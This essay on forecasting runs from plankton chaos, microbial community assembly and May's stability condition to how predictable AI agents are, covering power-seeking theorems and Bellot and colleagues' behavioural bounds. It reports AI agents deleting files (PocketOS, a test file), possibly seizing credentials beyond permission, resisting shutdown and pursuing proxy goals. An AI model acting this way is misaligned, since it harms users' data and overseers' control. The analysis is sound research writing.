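In *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants*, Petchey, Pontarp and colleagues (2015) proposed the forecast horizon as a common measure of what can be forecast. A forecaster chooses how to score forecasts and the lowest score that is still useful. The horizon is the distance at which the average score falls below that threshold.

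The forecast horizon lengthens as forecasters improve. According to Pennekamp and colleagues, the score for weather forecasts a week ahead rose from about 40 per cent in the 1980s to 70 per cent in 2013, so someone who needed 60 per cent could use only the later forecasts. The horizon therefore measures realised predictability. Wesselkamp adds in *Predictability or pondering prediction* that it also depends on which reference forecast the model is compared with. A model that looks good on its own may do no better than the long-run average for the time of year.

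Forecast horizons can also be measured in space. Petchey and colleagues used bird counts from one place in North America to predict the mix of birds in another. With a threshold of 0.7 for the correlation between the two, the horizon was just over 600 kilometres. They suggest that ecologists could state horizons for other conditions too, for instance by saying that forecasts of a species' numbers are useful only up to 5 °C of warming.

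There is a formula for the horizon in time of a chaotic system, where errors in the measured starting state grow exponentially. If the error at the start is δ₀, the error after time t is about

δ_t ≈ δ₀ e^(λt).

The *Lyapunov exponent*, λ, is the rate at which two nearly identical starting states move apart. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches Δ, the largest error the forecaster can accept. Setting δ_t equal to Δ and solving for t gives the horizon T:

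T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling λ halves the horizon. Changes in δ₀ and Δ matter much less, because they are inside the logarithm. If λ is negative, errors shrink and the horizon is infinite.

### Eight years of plankton

*Chaos in a long-term experiment with a plankton community* (Benincà, Huisman and colleagues, 2008) estimated λ for a real food web. The food web lived in a plastic container with a layer of sediment and 90 litres of water from the Baltic Sea, kept in a laboratory at a steady temperature with a regular cycle of light. The researchers divided the organisms into ten groups, from bacteria to small crustaceans, and counted them twice a week. Their analysis covers 2,319 days.

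The populations rose and fell by several orders of magnitude, although conditions outside the food web stayed the same. The researchers trained a neural network on the counts, and its forecasts for a few days ahead accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of the variation in most groups. Its forecasts for 15 to 30 days ahead, which is five to 15 plankton generations, were much worse. For comparison, the limit for local weather forecasts is about two weeks.

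Random shocks can also make forecasts less accurate over time, so falling accuracy doesn't prove chaos. Benincà and colleagues therefore used two methods to estimate λ, which must be positive if the system is chaotic. The first measured how quickly similar states in the record moved apart, and gave an average of 0.057 per day. The second used a fitted model to exclude the effect of noise, and gave 0.04 per day for the whole food web.

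Suppose a biologist measures a plankton population to within 10 per cent and can accept an error of 50 per cent. With λ = 0.057 per day, the horizon is ln(50/10)/0.057, or about 28 days. Better measurements would extend it as follows:

| Error in the first measurement | Forecast horizon |
| --- | --- |
| 10 per cent | 28 days |
| 1 per cent | 69 days |
| 0.1 per cent | 109 days |

Each tenfold reduction in measurement error adds ln(10)/0.057, or about 40 days, to the forecast horizon, however small the error already is. If the error comes from counting only a sample of the organisms, reducing it tenfold requires a sample about 100 times as large. The sample for the last row would then have to be 10,000 times as large as the sample for the first, for a horizon less than four times as long.

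Even these figures are optimistic, since the formula assumes that the forecaster knows exactly how the populations change. Petchey and colleagues simulated a single chaotic population and found that when its growth rate was very uncertain, the horizon was short no matter how well the forecaster knew its starting size. Random births and deaths also kept the horizon short, whatever else the forecaster knew.

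Forecasters can partly overcome this by correcting the forecast whenever a new measurement arrives, as weather services do. Massoud, Huisman and colleagues (2018), in *Probing the limits of predictability*, tried this on data from the same plankton, using a simple model of two predators and two prey. In one version of the model, feeding in every measurement, at intervals of 3.35 days, reduced the typical error by three quarters. The plankton were no easier to predict months ahead, but a manager who can act within days may not need a forecast that far ahead.

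### Which way will a disturbance push?

Predicting whether a population will rise or fall is less demanding than predicting its exact size. But the ecologist Peter Yodzis found that even the direction was often undetermined after lasting disturbances, such as adding fish to a lake and keeping them there. Petchey and colleagues explain that he counted the direction of an effect as determined if it was the same in at least 95 per cent of cases, given the uncertainty about how strongly the species affect one another.

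Indirect effects make it hard to predict whether removing one species will increase or reduce another. Suppose a fishery removes all the pike from a lake. Pike eat perch, so the perch gain 5 tonnes. But pike also eat roach, which compete with young perch for food, and the extra roach reduce the perch by 4 tonnes. With these invented figures, the perch gain 1 tonne overall. If both the 5 and the 4 could be wrong by 2 tonnes, the result could be anything from a loss of 3 tonnes to a gain of 5. In a real lake, many more such chains of effects link any two species, and an error in estimating any of them can reverse the predicted direction of the change.

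In *Predicting community responses to perturbations in the face of imperfect knowledge*, Novak, Wootton and colleagues (2011) found in simulations that this becomes a serious problem with only about 25 interacting pairs of species. They also found that even poor estimates of interaction strengths gave better predictions than knowing only whether each effect is positive or negative. Petchey and colleagues cite experiments whose results ecologists predicted well. Still, a less detailed prediction is not always safer, because in a connected system predicting whether something will go up or down may be nearly as hard as predicting by how much.

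### What repeats when the species differ

Some less detailed predictions succeed. Benincà, quoted in Science 2.0's *Chaos in food webs*, thought that for the long term "we can at best indicate within which boundaries species will fluctuate". That is a pattern prediction, and a population that left the boundaries would refute it. Forecasting a total across species can also help. In a simulation by Petchey and colleagues in which species competed and evolved, their total mass had a longer forecast horizon than the numbers of any one species. When the species did not evolve, the two horizons were about the same.

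Bacteria allow a more direct test, because researchers can grow many communities side by side. Estrela, Sánchez and Rebolleda-Gómez (2021), in *Multi-Replicated Enrichment Communities as a Model System in Microbial Ecology*, describe such an experiment by their group at Yale University. The researchers took bacteria from 12 samples of soil and plants and used each sample to start seven or eight identical cultures, with glucose as the only food. They moved a little of each culture into fresh liquid every 48 hours, 12 times in all, which allowed about 84 generations.

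For nine of the 12 samples, replicate cultures from the same sample settled into more than one combination of species. Yet nearly all the cultures, whatever sample they came from, had similar proportions of the same two families, Enterobacteriaceae and Pseudomonadaceae. (A family is a broad group of related species.) So someone who knew only that the food was glucose could have predicted the families fairly well but not the species.

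Any collection looks more uniform when sorted into fewer groups, so a prediction about broad groups can be reliable but uninformative, such as the prediction that every culture will consist entirely of bacteria. Predicting the families is informative because their mix changed with the food. On citrate the same two families dominated in a different ratio, and on leucine the Enterobacteriaceae were rare or absent. A program trained to guess from a culture's mix of families which of the three foods it had received was right about 97 per cent of the time.

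Estrela and colleagues also have an explanation for the pattern. Enterobacteriaceae grow quickly on glucose and release acetate and other acids as waste, and Pseudomonadaceae live on the waste. In later experiments, another family sometimes took over one of these roles. The more dependable prediction is therefore that a glucose culture will contain some bacteria that eat the sugar and others that eat the waste.

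Knowing how cells process food helps ecologists make predictions about foods they haven't tested. Vila, Goldford and colleagues (2023), in *Metabolic similarity and the predictability of microbial community assembly*, used a model of a cell's chemistry to calculate how similarly it processes any two foods. They then grew 62 microbial strains on 19 foods. The more similar two foods were by this measure, the more closely the strains' growth rates on them matched (a correlation of 0.72). The researchers also used the measure to predict which communities would form on new foods. The relationship between similarity and growth held among foods that cells process like sugars, but not among those that enter the cell's chemistry at a later stage.

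Other communities have been less regular. Estrela and colleagues discuss an experiment with bacteria from pitcher plants, which trap and digest insects. Ten communities grew on the same ground-up insects but came to contain different bacterial families. They had similar total mass and respiration but differed in their ability to break down chitin, the material of insect shells. The starting sample also matters. In *Determinism of microbial community assembly by drastic environmental change*, all five cultures of bacteria from the upper part of a river developed the same dominant group on a glucose medium, while cultures from further downstream split between two patterns.

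*Diverse Microbial Communities Assemble on Both Recalcitrant and Labile Carbon Sources* (Prabhakara, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) most directly challenges the Yale experiment. The researchers grew bacteria from garden compost in five glucose cultures and five cellulose cultures for four rounds of 14 days, sampling them daily. In glucose, the leading strains rose and were then replaced by others within a single round. By the fourth round, one strain of *Pseudomonas* was prominent in three of the glucose cultures and scarce in the other two. The researchers concluded that selection had not made the communities converge strongly, and that the regularity in the Yale experiment depended on how the Yale group had grown its bacteria.

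The two results conflict less than this suggests. Prabhakara and colleagues also found that the replicates largely shared their dominant types and differed mostly in the rare ones. When they used a measure that accounts for how closely strains are related, the replicates did not split into diverging groups, which suggests that close relatives were replacing one another. The communities' functions also seemed stable, though the researchers inferred them from a marker gene rather than measuring them directly.

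The growing conditions were also very different. Vila and colleagues describe the Yale group's method as a 125-fold dilution every 48 hours, which leaves slow-growing bacteria little chance. The compost bacteria were diluted 20-fold every 14 days, so they spent most of each round living on waste and dead cells after the glucose had run out. Prabhakara and colleagues also mention that the earlier cultures were shaken, but Vila and colleagues write that their group did not shake them, so shaking probably can't explain the difference. The claim that bacteria on glucose converge on the same families is false in general, though it may well be true for bacteria that get fresh glucose every two days. Anyone relying on the prediction would need to know that it includes this condition.

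### A prediction that names no species

In 1972 Robert May, a physicist turned ecologist, found a way to predict whether a large community would be stable without knowing anything about its particular species. A community is stable if it returns to balance after a small disturbance. Many ecologists at the time believed complex communities were more stable than simple ones.

May started from the community matrix, a table of the direct effects that species have on one another. *Predicting global community properties from uncertain estimates of interaction strengths* (2015) notes that small errors in this table lead to large errors in predictions about individual species, the problem Yodzis ran into. May filled in the table at random and asked what would be true of nearly all such tables.

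Take a community in balance, and let x_i be the distance of species i from its balanced population. May assumed that each species would return to balance at a rate of 1 if left alone, while the other species push it up or down:

dx_i/dt = −x_i + Σ_j a_ij x_j.

Here a_ij is the effect of species j on species i. There are S species, and a share C of the pairs interact. For those pairs, a_ij is a random number of typical size σ, equally likely to be positive or negative. For all other pairs, it is zero.

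Each species then receives pushes from about SC others. If a disturbance has moved every species by about x, each push has a size of about σx. The pushes go in both directions and mostly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of their number, to about σx√(SC). The pull back towards balance has a size of x. The disturbance dies away if the pull is stronger than the total push, which gives May's condition:

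σ√(SC) < 1.

This is only a sketch. The full argument uses the eigenvalues of the matrix, which give the rates at which disturbances grow or shrink. It also shows that a large random community is almost certainly stable just below the limit and almost certainly unstable just above it.

With 100 species, a tenth of the pairs interacting and σ = 0.2, the left-hand side is 0.2 × √10, or 0.63, so the community is stable. With 400 species it is 0.2 × √40, or 1.26, and the community is unstable. The limit for these values of C and σ is 250 species. This prediction doesn't require identifying any species, and it doesn't show which ones will decline. A set of random 400-species communities that reliably returned to balance would refute it.

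An unstable community doesn't necessarily collapse, either. Benincà and colleagues point out that the Baltic plankton food web persisted for hundreds of generations without settling into a balance.

The usual objection to May's result is that real food webs are not random. For example, if every interacting pair is a predator and its prey, their effects on each other always have opposite signs. If the strengths of these effects are otherwise random and follow a bell curve, the left-hand side of the condition is multiplied by 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36. The value for the community of 400 species is then 0.46, well inside the stable range. Many weak links may also make food webs more stable. Structure can also affect Yodzis's problem. Iles and Novak's *Complexity Increases Predictability in Allometrically-Constrained Food Webs* argues that in webs organised by body size, greater complexity makes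 the response to a disturbance easier to predict.

This objection weakens May's original formula more than his reasoning. Adding one general fact about the connections, that predators gain what their prey lose, was enough to reverse the prediction, still without a list of species. A language model isn't random either, because training sets its weights. An equivalent of May's condition for AI would have to start from some regularity that training produces in the weights, which a theorem about random networks can't supply.

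### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

The contrast between species and families closely resembles a result from Du and colleagues, who found that a change of rounding altered the text of most of a model's programs but seldom affected whether they worked. For models as for bacteria, however, researchers have to discover which coarse descriptions are stable. Biologists had already classified bacteria into families when they looked for patterns, but categories such as "destructive action" are newer, and a model may not behave the same way across all the cases in such a category.

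In some respects AI developers are much better off than ecologists. Benincà and colleagues had one container of plankton and needed eight years of data. A developer can start 1,000 copies of an agent from the same state and change a single folder name in half of them. Comparing the two halves answers Yodzis's question without adding up uncertain indirect effects. The result can be unexpected. When Anthropic's researchers strengthened directions associated with peacefulness inside a model, its behaviour became more destructive. But they could undo the change and try another, whereas an ecologist who removes the pike from a lake can't restore the lake to its earlier state.

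An exact copy run with the same inputs, random numbers and arithmetic also has no starting error, so δ₀ is zero and the horizon is infinite. When there is an error, it grows unevenly, unlike the errors in May's equations or the plankton. In the test by Thinking Machines, rounding errors had no effect on the answers until two tokens were nearly tied. A single value of λ would therefore be a poor description of how errors grow in a model's text. An agent can still have a forecast horizon, measured in steps, but developers would have to find it by comparing forecasts with actual runs.

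An agent's forecast is also easier to correct along the way, as Massoud and colleagues did with theirs, because software can record every command. Correcting the forecast only helps if there is time to act between the warning and the damage. At PocketOS, the agent did the damage with a single call, so anyone watching would have had to stop it before it made that call.

Retraining makes prediction harder, and evolution poses a similar problem for ecologists. In *Community composition of microbial microcosms follows simple assembly rules at evolutionary timescales*, Meroz, Tovi and colleagues (2021) measured how quickly evolution makes old data useless. They grew bacteria in pairs and in groups of three for about 400 generations, and used the pairs to predict the proportions in the groups of three. At first the predictions scored 0.84, against 0.73 for guessing equal shares. For the groups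 of three at generation 400, predictions from pairs measured at generation 70 scored 0.76, not significantly better than guessing, while predictions from pairs measured at generation 400 scored 0.83.

So the rule for combining pairs into threes still held, but the measurements were out of date. A developer who updates a model may be in the same position. The method of testing could still be sound even though the old results no longer apply, and the developer would find this out only by testing the new version.

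The plankton experiment had no equivalent of an attacker. Suppose one request in 10,000 makes an agent delete files it should keep. Ordinary users will rarely send such a request, so a statistical forecast based on their behaviour may be quite accurate. But an attacker who finds one can send it every time. The forecast then fails because someone has deliberately chosen a situation that makes it fail, and more data on ordinary use would not have prevented that.

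Applying results in new conditions can cause problems even when nobody intends harm. *Functional biology in its natural context* (Bergelson, Kreitman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from thale cress, a small, well-studied plant. Experiments in greenhouses and growth chambers correctly identified the main genes that control when it flowers there, but in natural conditions most of the variation in flowering came from other genes, those of the plant's internal clock.

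Tests of AI models also become less predictive under distribution shift, when the conditions of use differ from those of the test. The ecologists' remedy would be to state how far conditions can change, as well as how much time can pass, before a forecast stops being useful. Vila and colleagues could do this for bacteria because they knew enough chemistry to calculate how similar two foods are to a cell. A developer would need a comparable measure of how similar two tasks are to a model. For example, two clean-up tasks can look the same to a person but differ in a folder name that determines what the agent deletes.

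## How far do an agent's goals and past choices determine what it will do next?

People usually predict one another from what the other person wants and knows. They can try the same method with an AI agent, using the task its user has given it and the logs of its earlier work as evidence of what it treats as a good result. Knowing an agent's goal allows some confident predictions about outcomes. Its past choices are a weaker guide to what it will do in new situations, even with a complete record of them.

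### Expecting a win without foreseeing the moves

In the essay *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a weak player watching Garry Kasparov, a former world chess champion, play a lesser grandmaster called Mr. G. The weak player can only guess the next move by looking for the best one on the board, so the guess is the same whoever is playing. But the weak player still expects Kasparov to win. This belief has content, because a win for Mr. G would count against it, but it doesn't help predict any particular move. Kasparov makes a similar point about computers in Conversations with Tyler's *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity*, where he says that top players no longer play against them "because you know the outcome".

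The article *Vingean uncertainty* names this state of mind after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence, and an editor told him, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Yampolskiy's proof rests on the same difficulty, that anyone who could foresee every choice of a smarter mind would be equally smart. But the article holds that we can still know something about such a mind.

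It supports this with a thought experiment about the chess computer Deep Blue. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and an opponent with no idea which it will choose gives each a probability of 5 per cent. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using the opponent's probabilities. The opponent's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but the opponent expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A surprising move by Deep Blue is probably a good one that the opponent overlooked, whereas one by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The opponent therefore forecasts the result from knowing that Deep Blue selects moves that lead to a win, not from the forecasts of the separate moves.

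A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay replied that control systems ordinarily have predictable results even when their actions are hard to predict. If someone sets a thermostat to 20 °C, we can predict the room's temperature for months, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The result is predictable because the system adjusts its actions to produce it.

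When the player is weaker than the predictor, we can also predict something about the player's moves. *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* describes a model of how people choose moves. The model contains almost no knowledge of chess, and relies on the value that a strong chess program gives to each possible move, along with a few numbers for the player's skill. This only works if we have a program that judges the moves better than the player does, so it would be little use for predicting a system that is better than all our other programs.

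### What a known goal leaves open

Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict a single turn but is confident of arriving, and doesn't need to know where in the city the drive started. The prediction depends on the friend wanting the visitor to catch the flight, being able to plan a route and knowing the streets. It may fail if any of these conditions isn't met.

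The prediction also needs limits on what the agent can do. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and tip the board over. A coding agent can do many more kinds of things. If it can't finish a task with the tools it is permitted to use, it might look for a password that gives it access to others. A prediction that it will finish the task then includes finishing it by means the user would never have allowed.

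Even when all these conditions hold, we can predict only the result that the agent is aiming at. The airport passenger knows where the car will end up, but not whether the friend will run a red light on the way. Likewise, a user who asks a competent agent to free disk space can expect more free space, but can't be sure that the client's photographs will survive, because the agent can reach the goal with or without deleting them. Greater competence makes the agent more likely to succeed, but doesn't help us predict the side effects. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, quotes an extreme example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives every living person tumours so that it can test treatments on them. Someone who knew the goal could have predicted a cure, but might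 easily have failed to predict the method.

### Predictions for almost any goal

So far the agent's goal has been known, but a trained model's goal may not be. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, traces a way to predict behaviour without knowing the goal to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012, who argued that some things are useful for almost any goal. For example, an agent can't fetch coffee or make paperclips after someone has switched it off, so with either goal it has a reason to stay on. It also has a reason to keep its goal as it is, because a paperclip maker that comes to want fewer paperclips will probably make fewer. Money, information and computing power are useful for most goals too.

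*Instrumental convergence* is the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. Most of these intermediate goals are forms of power, meaning the ability to get what one wants, so later writers often describe the idea as the claim that AI agents will tend to seek power.

This is a pattern prediction, and how much it rules out depends on the version. Thorstad finds two claims in Bostrom's definition and adds a third that arguments about catastrophe need:

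- *Goal realization*: certain things, such as power, would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
- *Goal pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic goal pursuit*: they are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Goal realization is easy to believe, but it is a claim about what would be useful, so no behaviour could refute it. Goal pursuit does predict behaviour, but it doesn't follow from goal realization alone. Thorstad reports having many goals that money would help with, but no sufficient reason to rob a bank, because Thorstad also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI agent may also have several goals, some of which may count against taking power. Catastrophic goal pursuit is a much stronger claim still, since most people want some money but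 very few try to rule the world.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Several researchers have tried to replace the informal argument with mathematics. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) models the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A reward function gives every state a number, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. An optimal policy collects as much reward as possible in the long run. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An agent with γ close to 1 values rewards in the distant future almost as much as immediate ones.

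Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as the average, over many possible reward functions R, of how well an optimal agent could do from there:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E_R[ V*_R(s) − R(s) ].

V*_R(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent can't control it. The factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

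Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A permanently switched-off agent stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of a single random number. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With nine states to choose from, its power is 9/10.

The main theorems describe what is optimal under "most" reward functions. For example, an agent might have to settle permanently in one of three states, called Off, A and B, with rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. There are six ways to assign the rewards. Off gets the highest reward in two of them, and in the other four the best policy is to stay on. With 1,000 states, Off would be best in only one in every 1,000 arrangements.

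Turner and colleagues prove this kind of result for far more complicated environments. They take any reward function and consider all the ways of rearranging its values among the states. If the long-run outcomes of one option include a copy of those of another, then at least as many rearrangements favour the first option as favour the second. Their example is Pac-Man without its usual scoring. If a ghost on the left will kill the player, going left leads only to "game over", while other directions lead to thousands of possible futures. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid the ghost, even though few of them resemble the real score.

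If an agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited time, the theorem predicts where it will tend to end up, but not how it will get there. For example, a robot may pass through a spot even if it tends not to stay there for ever. Turner and colleagues also give an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. They say they don't yet formally understand when agents that seek power in this sense will take it from others.

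### Trained models are not random draws

Turner and colleagues' results cover only optimal policies in finite environments, and they acknowledge that policies learned in complicated environments are rarely optimal, even superhuman ones. Turner and Tadepalli partly removed this restriction in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They extended the theorems to "retargetable" decision-makers, roughly those that one can redirect from one outcome to another by changing a setting such as the reward function. These include any decision-maker whose choices depend only on the expected utility of the outcomes, whether or not it picks the best one. (Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.)

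The counting is harder to defend because it weights every rearrangement of the rewards equally, so a reward function that favours some meaningless arrangement of pixels counts as much as one that a developer might choose. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but warn that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorems therefore describe what to expect if we know nothing about an agent's goal. As with May's theorem about random food webs, we would need to know what training produces, in this case which goals, before applying them to a language model.

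Thorstad argues that extreme goals become less likely as models are trained on a wider range of situations. Many standard examples of agents with the wrong goal are very simple systems, and Thorstad thinks a model trained on most of human knowledge is less likely to make such mistakes. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

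This is decent evidence that the model can recognise a bad plan, but weaker evidence about what an agent would do with a real task and real tools. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, deleted a test file even while its internal feature for rule-breaking was active.

Tarsney takes a middle position, proving that power is useful to different degrees, and on several definitions, for most randomly generated goals of agents that maximise expected utility. But the paper also proves that neither power nor any other convergent goal can rank every pair of options. Suppose an agent can take control of either a bank or a laboratory. Each would give the agent something the other wouldn't, and which is more useful depends on the agent's goals. Knowing that the agent will seek power then isn't enough to predict which it will choose. The prediction that an agent will seek power is more informative when the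 agent could gain nearly absolute power, which would put almost every outcome within its reach.

Instrumental convergence is better as a default expectation than as a forecast for a particular model. Many goals would lead an agent to resist being switched off, so developers have a reason to test for this. But they can't infer from instrumental convergence how often a given trained model will resist, or whether training has already removed the tendency.

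### Two explanations of the same behaviour

If nobody knows what goal a system has learned, its past choices might reveal it. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) of Google DeepMind worked out how much an observer can conclude from those choices. They began with assumptions that favour the observer, who knows what the agent is trying to maximise and has unlimited data on the results of every decision available to it.

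Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent acts as though it had a *world model*, represented as a structural causal model. This is a list of variables, each with a rule that sets its value from other variables and hidden random factors. One can use such a model to work out what would happen if somebody fixed a variable from outside, for instance by giving a patient a drug that sets their blood pressure. The agent chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to its world model. They claim only that a world model can describe what the system does, and make no claim about how it works inside.

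An agent is *grounded* in an environment if its world model gives the correct probabilities for the results of every decision there. This might be a reasonable assumption for an agent with a lot of practice in that environment. The observer can't see the agent's world model, but can rule out any model that would give the wrong probabilities. The remaining models are the valid ones.

Now suppose the conditions change. For two decisions d and d*, the *preference gap* is

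Δ(d, d*) = E[Y | d] − E[Y | d*],

where Y is the utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the agent's world model supplies both expected values under the new conditions. If Δ is positive, the agent prefers d. An agent is *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because some alternative is better in every valid world model. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out every decision except one. Strong predictability therefore supports a specific prediction. Weak predictability only shows what the agent will not do, but that may be enough for safety if the excluded decision is the dangerous one.

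Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Patients belong to five equally common types, which neither the AI nor the observer can see. Blood pressure Z is either 0 or 1, and Y is 1 if the patient recovers. The AI is grounded, so it knows how often each result occurs with each treatment. A hospital then wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at 1. The table gives two world models, A and B, that both fit everything observed so far.

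| Patient type | Usual Z | Recovers at usual Z (treatment 0 / 1) | Model A with Z fixed at 1 (treatment 0 / 1) | Model B with Z fixed at 1 (treatment 0 / 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
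| Share who recover | | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

Without the second drug, treatment 1 works for 60 per cent of patients and treatment 0 for 40 per cent. An AI with either model would prescribe treatment 1 to the average patient, so an observer could not tell which model it has. With the second drug, treatments 1 and 0 have values of 0.8 and 0.2 in model A, so an AI with that model would still choose treatment 1. In model B the values are 0.4 and 0.8, so an AI with that model would switch to treatment 0.

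The models match for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure is 1 anyway, and differ only for types 2, 3 and 5, whom nobody has ever seen with a blood pressure of 1. More data from the same hospital would never help us choose between the models, because every new patient of these three types would also have a blood pressure of 0 before taking the drug.

### How much the observer can rule out

We can find the limits on the preference gap by separating the patients whose response is known from the rest. With treatment 1, types 1 and 4, who make up 0.4 of patients, are certain to recover at a blood pressure of 1. Any number of patients in the other three types might recover, so the value of treatment 1 under the second drug is between 0.4 and 1. With treatment 0, only type 4 is certain to recover, so the value of treatment 0 is between 0.2 and 0.8.

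The worst case for treatment 1 combines its own lowest value with the highest value of treatment 0:

Δ(1, 0) ≥ 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4.

The worst case for treatment 0 is the reverse:

Δ(0, 1) ≥ 0.2 − 1 = −0.8.

The observer can rule out treatment 0 only if the smallest possible Δ(1, 0) is above zero, and treatment 1 only if the smallest possible Δ(0, 1) is above zero. Both minimums are negative, so the AI might choose either treatment and isn't even weakly predictable. Its past behaviour still gives some information, because without it either Δ could be as low as −1.

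Bellot and colleagues prove that these limits are exact, meaning that a valid world model exists at each of them. Model B is already at the limit of −0.4. In a model that reaches −0.8, all three unfamiliar types would have to recover with treatment 1 and none with treatment 0.

When the AI knows nothing else about the patient and the treatment doesn't affect blood pressure, their general condition for ruling out d* in favour of d becomes quite simple:

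P_d(Z = 1, Y = 1) − P_d*(Z = 1, Y = 1) > 1 − P(Z = 1).

The left side is d's lead over d* among patients already seen under the new conditions, measured as a share of all patients. The right side is the share of patients never seen under those conditions. In the example, treatment 1 has a lead of 0.2, but the unseen share is 0.6. If 90 per cent of patients had a natural blood pressure of 1 and the lead were still 0.2, the unseen share would be only 0.1, so the observer could be certain that the AI won't choose treatment 0.

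The same problem can occur with the coding agent. Suppose every folder with "old" in its name in all its past work held files that nobody needed. The agent may delete such folders because of the name, or because it has checked the contents. Both explanations fit every entry in the log, but they lead to opposite predictions about whether it will delete the client's photographs in "output_old". More logs of the usual kind would not show which explanation is right, but a test with valuable files in a folder named "old" might.

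### Vague changes and more environments

The observer can predict even less if the change itself is unclear. Suppose the AI learns that something about patients' blood pressure will be different at a new hospital, but not what. Bellot and colleagues prove that nobody can then rule out any decision, whatever the AI did before. The AI might interpret the change in any way, so each preference gap could be anywhere from −1 to 1.

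Partial information about the change can tighten the bounds on Δ. In one version of the example, the AI moves to an older population in which 90 per cent of patients have a blood pressure of 1, compared with 40 per cent in training. Nobody knows what causes the difference. For patients with that blood pressure, Δ(1, 0) is then at least −0.55, but Δ(0, 1) can still be as low as −1.

Experience of more environments also helps. In an invented example, the new conditions fix both blood pressure and diet, and only 20 per cent of ordinary patients already match on both, which leaves 80 per cent unseen. If the AI is also grounded in a clinic that puts everyone on the new diet, and 40 per cent of the patients there have the right blood pressure, the unseen share falls to 60 per cent. Bellot and colleagues prove that adding environments that already fix some of the relevant variables never loosens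 the limits and can tighten them. So a developer who wants to predict an agent should vary the conditions that are likely to change after release, instead of collecting more data under the usual ones.

Even if the environment stays the same, an observer cannot learn some facts about an AI's world model from its behaviour. One definition of fairness asks whether a person would have got the same result had they belonged to a different group, for example another sex. Bellot and colleagues define a fairness gap as the difference that changing the group would make to expected utility, according to the AI's own world model. If people in the original group have an average utility of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, the gap can be anywhere from −0.7 to 0.3. The range of possible gaps always has a width of 1 and includes zero. An observer can therefore never conclude from behaviour alone that the AI's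 decisions are unfair, or close to fair, by this definition under its own world model.

Other judgements are easier to infer. If 90 per cent of patients would recover with the usual treatment and 50 per cent with another, a grounded AI's world model must imply that switching everyone to the other treatment would harm between 40 and 50 per cent of them. Harm here means that a patient would have recovered with the usual treatment but does not recover with the other. Whether behaviour reveals what an AI "thinks" about its decisions therefore depends a lot on the exact question.

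### Imperfect agents and proxy goals

Real agents don't always choose the option with the highest expected utility. Bellot and colleagues allow for this with a number λ, the smallest difference in utility that reliably affects the agent's choice. An observer can then rule out a decision only if some alternative is better by more than λ in every valid world model. In the case with 90 per cent of patients already at the new blood pressure, treatment 1 was better by at least 0.1, so if λ is 0.15, the agent might still choose treatment 0.

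A mistaken assumption about the goal can matter more. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It also came to value the keys themselves, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Keys had been a *proxy* for the intended goal, meaning that collecting them went along with success in training but was not the same as success.

In the medical example, suppose the AI cares about its own measure of health, Y*, rather than real recovery, Y. If the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, past results place no limit on the preference gap. Now suppose that whenever a patient recovers, Y* also registers a success with probability at least 0.9. Treatment 1 is then worth at least 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 to the AI. Treatment 0 could be worth as much as 1, because Y* might count patients as healthy when they haven't recovered. The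 smallest possible Δ(1, 0) is therefore 0.36 − 1 = −0.64.

The table compares the limits under the different assumptions.

| What the observer assumes | Smallest Δ(1, 0) | Smallest Δ(0, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI is grounded and maximises real recovery | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The AI's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The AI maximises a proxy that counts at least 90 per cent of real recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
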